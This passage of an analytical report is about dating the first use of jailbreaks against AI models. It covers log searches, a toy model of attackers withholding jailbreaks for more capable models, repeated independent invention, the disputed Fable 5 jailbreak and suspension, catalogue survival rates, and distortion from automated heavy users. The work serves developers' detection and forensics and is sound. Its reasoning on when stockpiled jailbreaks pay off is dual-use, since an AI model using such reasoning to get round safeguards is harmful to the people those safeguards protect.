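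Following individual users is harder still. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks and was left with 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, about 1.4 each, so the data can seldom show how long one person kept using a jailbreak. The study also stopped at September 2024 because automated requests repeating the same template caused huge spikes in daily traffic after that. Anyone counting a jailbreak by its repeated wording would have to separate it from this traffic.

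WildChat could still improve the dates from 2023. If a search found an Anarchy prompt in a conversation from March 2023, the family's latest possible start would move from 3 April to the date of that conversation. The log can't provide earlier dates for six of the 11 large families, because they had already appeared on Reddit, Discord or a website when it began on 9 March. The search would be more useful for the two large families that appeared after Anarchy, on 28 May and 16 August, because WildChat had been recording for months by then.

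## Withheld jailbreaks, repeated invention and heavy users

Users of the Anarchy prompts sent them to a model but kept them private, so the prompts reached websites late. Someone can also write down a jailbreak and leave it unused for a year, whereas a virus dies out unless it keeps infecting people. People invent the same technique more than once, carry techniques from old models to new ones, and automate their requests. Each of these habits can move an estimated start date by weeks or months.

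### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker who uses a jailbreak risks losing it, because the developer may notice and block it. If more capable models are coming, the same jailbreak may be worth more later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, sets out a toy model of this choice. The chance that a saved jailbreak still works halves every h months, since the developer may improve its safeguards or somebody else may find and report the technique. Meanwhile the capability of AI models doubles every τ months. The post assumes that a jailbreak worth 1 unit today is worth 2 units after one doubling, 3 after two, and so on. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

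2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2 / h a month. The second grows at a rate of 1 / (τ + Δ) a month, which falls as the wait gets longer. Waiting stops paying when the two rates are equal, so

best wait = h / ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. For τ, the post uses 4.3 months, the rate at which the research nonprofit METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling. The formula then gives these results:

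| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times |

The first three half-lives are illustrations. The last is close to Ablon and Bogart's estimate, cited in the post, of the median time before someone discovers and discloses a secret software exploit.

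With a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only a fifth and leaves a 40% chance of getting nothing. An attacker who dislikes risk, or who needs money this month, would use the jailbreak at once. The result also depends heavily on assuming that value grows by one unit per doubling. If value itself doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker should wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life were six months, but not wait at all if it were four. The post acknowledges that its assumption could be wrong in either direction.

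It also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. The model is only an argument that stockpiling jailbreaks could make sense. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling them, as others stockpile software exploits, but describes no case of anyone doing so.

If people do withhold jailbreaks, the assumption that use begins soon after invention fails. Suppose somebody devises a jailbreak on 1 March, waits 4.4 months and begins using it in mid-July. The developer first detects it on 1 August and correctly estimates that use began in mid-July. Anyone who takes that for the date of invention is more than four months too late, and better statistics can't correct the error because there was no use to detect during those months.

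The inventor probably tested the jailbreak in March. If the developer detects 1% of uses, five tests have about a 5% chance of producing a detection, which staff might dismiss as an isolated flag. A developer that keeps such unexplained flags after the ordinary logs expire can search them once it recognises the jailbreak. One match from March would show that the technique existed before the summer.

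### When several people find the same technique

Two people can devise the same jailbreak independently, whereas a disease outbreak usually has one source. Skilled testers find jailbreaks quickly. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute had broken every system it tested, taking between 10 minutes and 7 hours. CNAS says the institute needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer agentic work.

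These results all come from one institute, and they show that it is easy to find a jailbreak, not that two people would find the same one. The chance of that depends more on how many jailbreaks there are to find than on how quickly people find them. The ecologists' two-sample method can estimate that number. Suppose two teams, working independently, each find 10 jailbreaks. If 8 are on both lists, there are probably only 12 or 13 to find, and other people will soon find the same ones. If only one is on both lists, there are about 100, and a second invention of any particular one is much less likely. Some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, so the lists will overlap more than the method assumes, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

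A developer could make this comparison with duplicate submissions to its bounty programme, but public evidence is thinner. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and expected further testing to uncover similar methods. This is weak evidence of repeated invention, because similar methods aren't necessarily the same method and a team that returns for a second round already knows what worked in the first. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. Repeated invention is a serious possibility for techniques at the top of that scale and unlikely for those at the bottom.

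OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and the results of such searches could provide another clue. If a search finds a technique in May and outsiders use it in June, the developer knows that others could have found it in May without a leak or shared source.

If several people invent the same jailbreak independently, an estimate that assumes a single inventor can be too early or too late. Suppose five people find a technique in the week after a model's release and each starts using it once a day, for a total of five uses a day. With a detection probability of 1% and a seven-day doubling time, the first-detection formula gives a median lag of 9 days if use starts at five a day and 21 days if it starts at one. An analyst who assumes a single inventor would date the start 12 days too early.

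Suppose one person finds the technique in March and uses it once a week without sharing it, and another finds it independently in May and posts it. Nearly all later uses descend from that post, so the estimated start will be in May. That is correct for the start of circulation but two months too late for first use.

Repeated invention distorts curve methods less than first-case methods, because the convolution equation counts all new uses in a period, whatever their origin. To date each origin, the developer first has to sort the detections by origin. Virologists did this with genomes when they dated lineages A and B of SARS-CoV-2 separately. The developer can use wording instead, because people who copy a prompt tend to copy its spelling mistakes too, and two inventors will seldom choose the same sentences. This test fails when somebody copies the idea but rewrites the text, because one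 origin then looks like two.

### Fable 5 and techniques older than the model

The release of Fable 5 illustrates that a developer can learn a lot from a firm starting date, but little about the technique itself. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
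| Soon afterwards | Pliny the Liberator claims on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| By 12 June | US officials learn of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed them |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 returns, with a new classifier |

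Accounts differ on what caused the suspension. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames Pliny's post. Anthropic names the Amazon report, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also mentions warnings about the Amazon researchers. CNAS says people at several other companies had jailbroken the model. It isn't public whether they had all found the same technique.

The jailbreak's severity is also disputed. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. CNAS reports that the administration relied on a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing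 how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Willison (2026) relays criticism from the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who described the supposed jailbreak as ordinary defensive work.

Anthropic has an interest in a low rating, but its comparison with weaker models is the most specific public evidence on either side. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, but this does not rule out less severe ones.

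The dispute affects the date as well as the rating. If a technique consists of requests that programmers make every day, a search of the logs will find matches within hours of release, nearly all from people doing their jobs. The estimated first use will then be the release date, regardless of when attackers started using the technique. The developer has to decide before searching which requests count, for example only those that ended in a working exploit.

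Any public use of Fable 5 before July must fall within about three days, an unusually short window. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared at 5 p.m. UTC on 9 June, and Anthropic received the directive about 76 hours later. Anthropic could at first search all the requests from those days, but with 30-day retention the last of them would have expired around 12 July. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company reviewed recent usage after Pliny's claim and found no case of anyone getting around its safeguards to produce dangerous content, though such a review would miss any case the company could not recognise.

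None of this limits how old a technique could be. The researchers in Moussouris's account tried the same requests on Mythos and Opus, and a method that works on several models may be older than the newest of them. Fable 5 was also suspended for 19 days, during which people could go on sharing a technique but could not use it on that model. Use on Fable 5 may therefore have begun at a high level on 9 June and resumed at a higher one on 1 July.

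A hypothetical example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose the developer detects 10 uses in the week from 1 July and 20 in the next, and knows that it detects 1% of uses. There were then about 1,000 uses in the first week. Counting back to one use a day, with use doubling every seven days, gives a start date of 16 May. That is more than three weeks before Fable 5's release, so it is too early for use on that model. It may also be too late for the start of the technique itself, which people could have been using on an older model since winter. The estimate fails because it assumes that use of a jailbreak on a new model starts from almost nothing.

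The fix is to estimate a start date for each model's series separately, no earlier than that model's release, and to estimate the starting level from the data. The developer can then search the logs of its older models and test the technique on those models. If it fails on all of them, it was probably new. If it works on any of them, the newest model's release date does not show how old the technique is.

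Some old jailbreaks still work on new models. The security company 0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model, and Hall reports the results for the company. By its count, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN runs a bounty programme and promotes a scanner for such tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that new models need testing. Hall doesn't say how harmful the answers were, and calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short.

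If the catalogue stayed the same and the 11 were among the 91, only 12% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5. Under the withholding model, an attacker would then have gained by saving one of the 91 only if Fable 5 was about eight times as valuable a target as Opus 4.8. But 0DIN rewards researchers who disclose jailbreaks, so developers may already have known about many of those in its catalogue, and a secret jailbreak might last longer.

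The decline was also uneven. On the same assumptions, 70% survived one release and 12% survived the next. A single half-life fits both figures only if the second interval was about six times as long as the first. New safeguards arrive with particular releases, so smooth decay is at best a rough description of how jailbreaks stop working.

### One account, thousands of uses

A company like 0DIN can distort the record. If it tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on the day a model comes out, the first use of each one on that model may be 0DIN's own test. Such testers also send far more requests than most people. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards of Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, according to Anthropic.

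An account that repeats a jailbreak 1,000 times adds 1,000 uses but no new users, unlike a COVID-19 superspreader, who infects other people. The number of uses can therefore grow quickly while the jailbreak barely spreads. In this invented example, the developer detects every use, ordinary accounts make 10 uses a week, and one person automates their use from the second week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
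|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Automated accounts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All accounts** | **16** | **20** | **25** |
| Uses by ordinary accounts | 160 | 190 | 240 |
| Uses by the automated account | 0 | 130 | 400 |
| **All uses** | **160** | **320** | **640** |

The number of uses doubles every week. Counting back from 160 uses in week 1 to the 10 uses that a single ordinary account makes takes four doublings, so the jailbreak appears to have started four weeks before week 1. The number of accounts grows by 25% a week, and counting back from 16 accounts to one takes about 12 weeks. A single automated account therefore makes the start estimated from uses about two months later than the start estimated from accounts.

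If the heavy user was there from the beginning, the error goes the other way, and the estimated start is too early. Suppose a testing company makes 1,000 uses every week, while 10, then 20, then 40 ordinary accounts make 10 uses each. Total uses over the three weeks are 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400, which is average growth of about 13% a week. Counting back at that rate to 10 uses a week puts the start about 39 weeks before the first of these weeks. Counting only the ordinary accounts, whose uses double every week, puts it three or four weeks before.

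Heavy users also make an estimate look more precise than it is. The Poisson distribution treats each use as independent, but uses from one account tend to share wording and timing, and the developer may catch all of them or none. In the invented case from the start of this report, the developer had 41 detections. If they came from 41 unconnected people, chance would typically shift the total by about 16%. If 38 came from one account and the other three from three different accounts, the developer has evidence about only four accounts, and the equivalent figure is 50%.

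Counting accounts is better than counting uses for dating the start of circulation, because circulation depends on how many unconnected people have the jailbreak. But one operator with many accounts can make a jailbreak seem to spread when it hasn't, and a reseller's few accounts can hide dozens of users. The developer can group accounts that share payment details or network addresses, count each group once from its first use, and exclude the testers it knows about. If the dates estimated from uses and from groups still differ by weeks, a few heavy users are probably the reason, and the date from groups is more reliable. The developer still has to count uses to work out how many conversations to review for harm.
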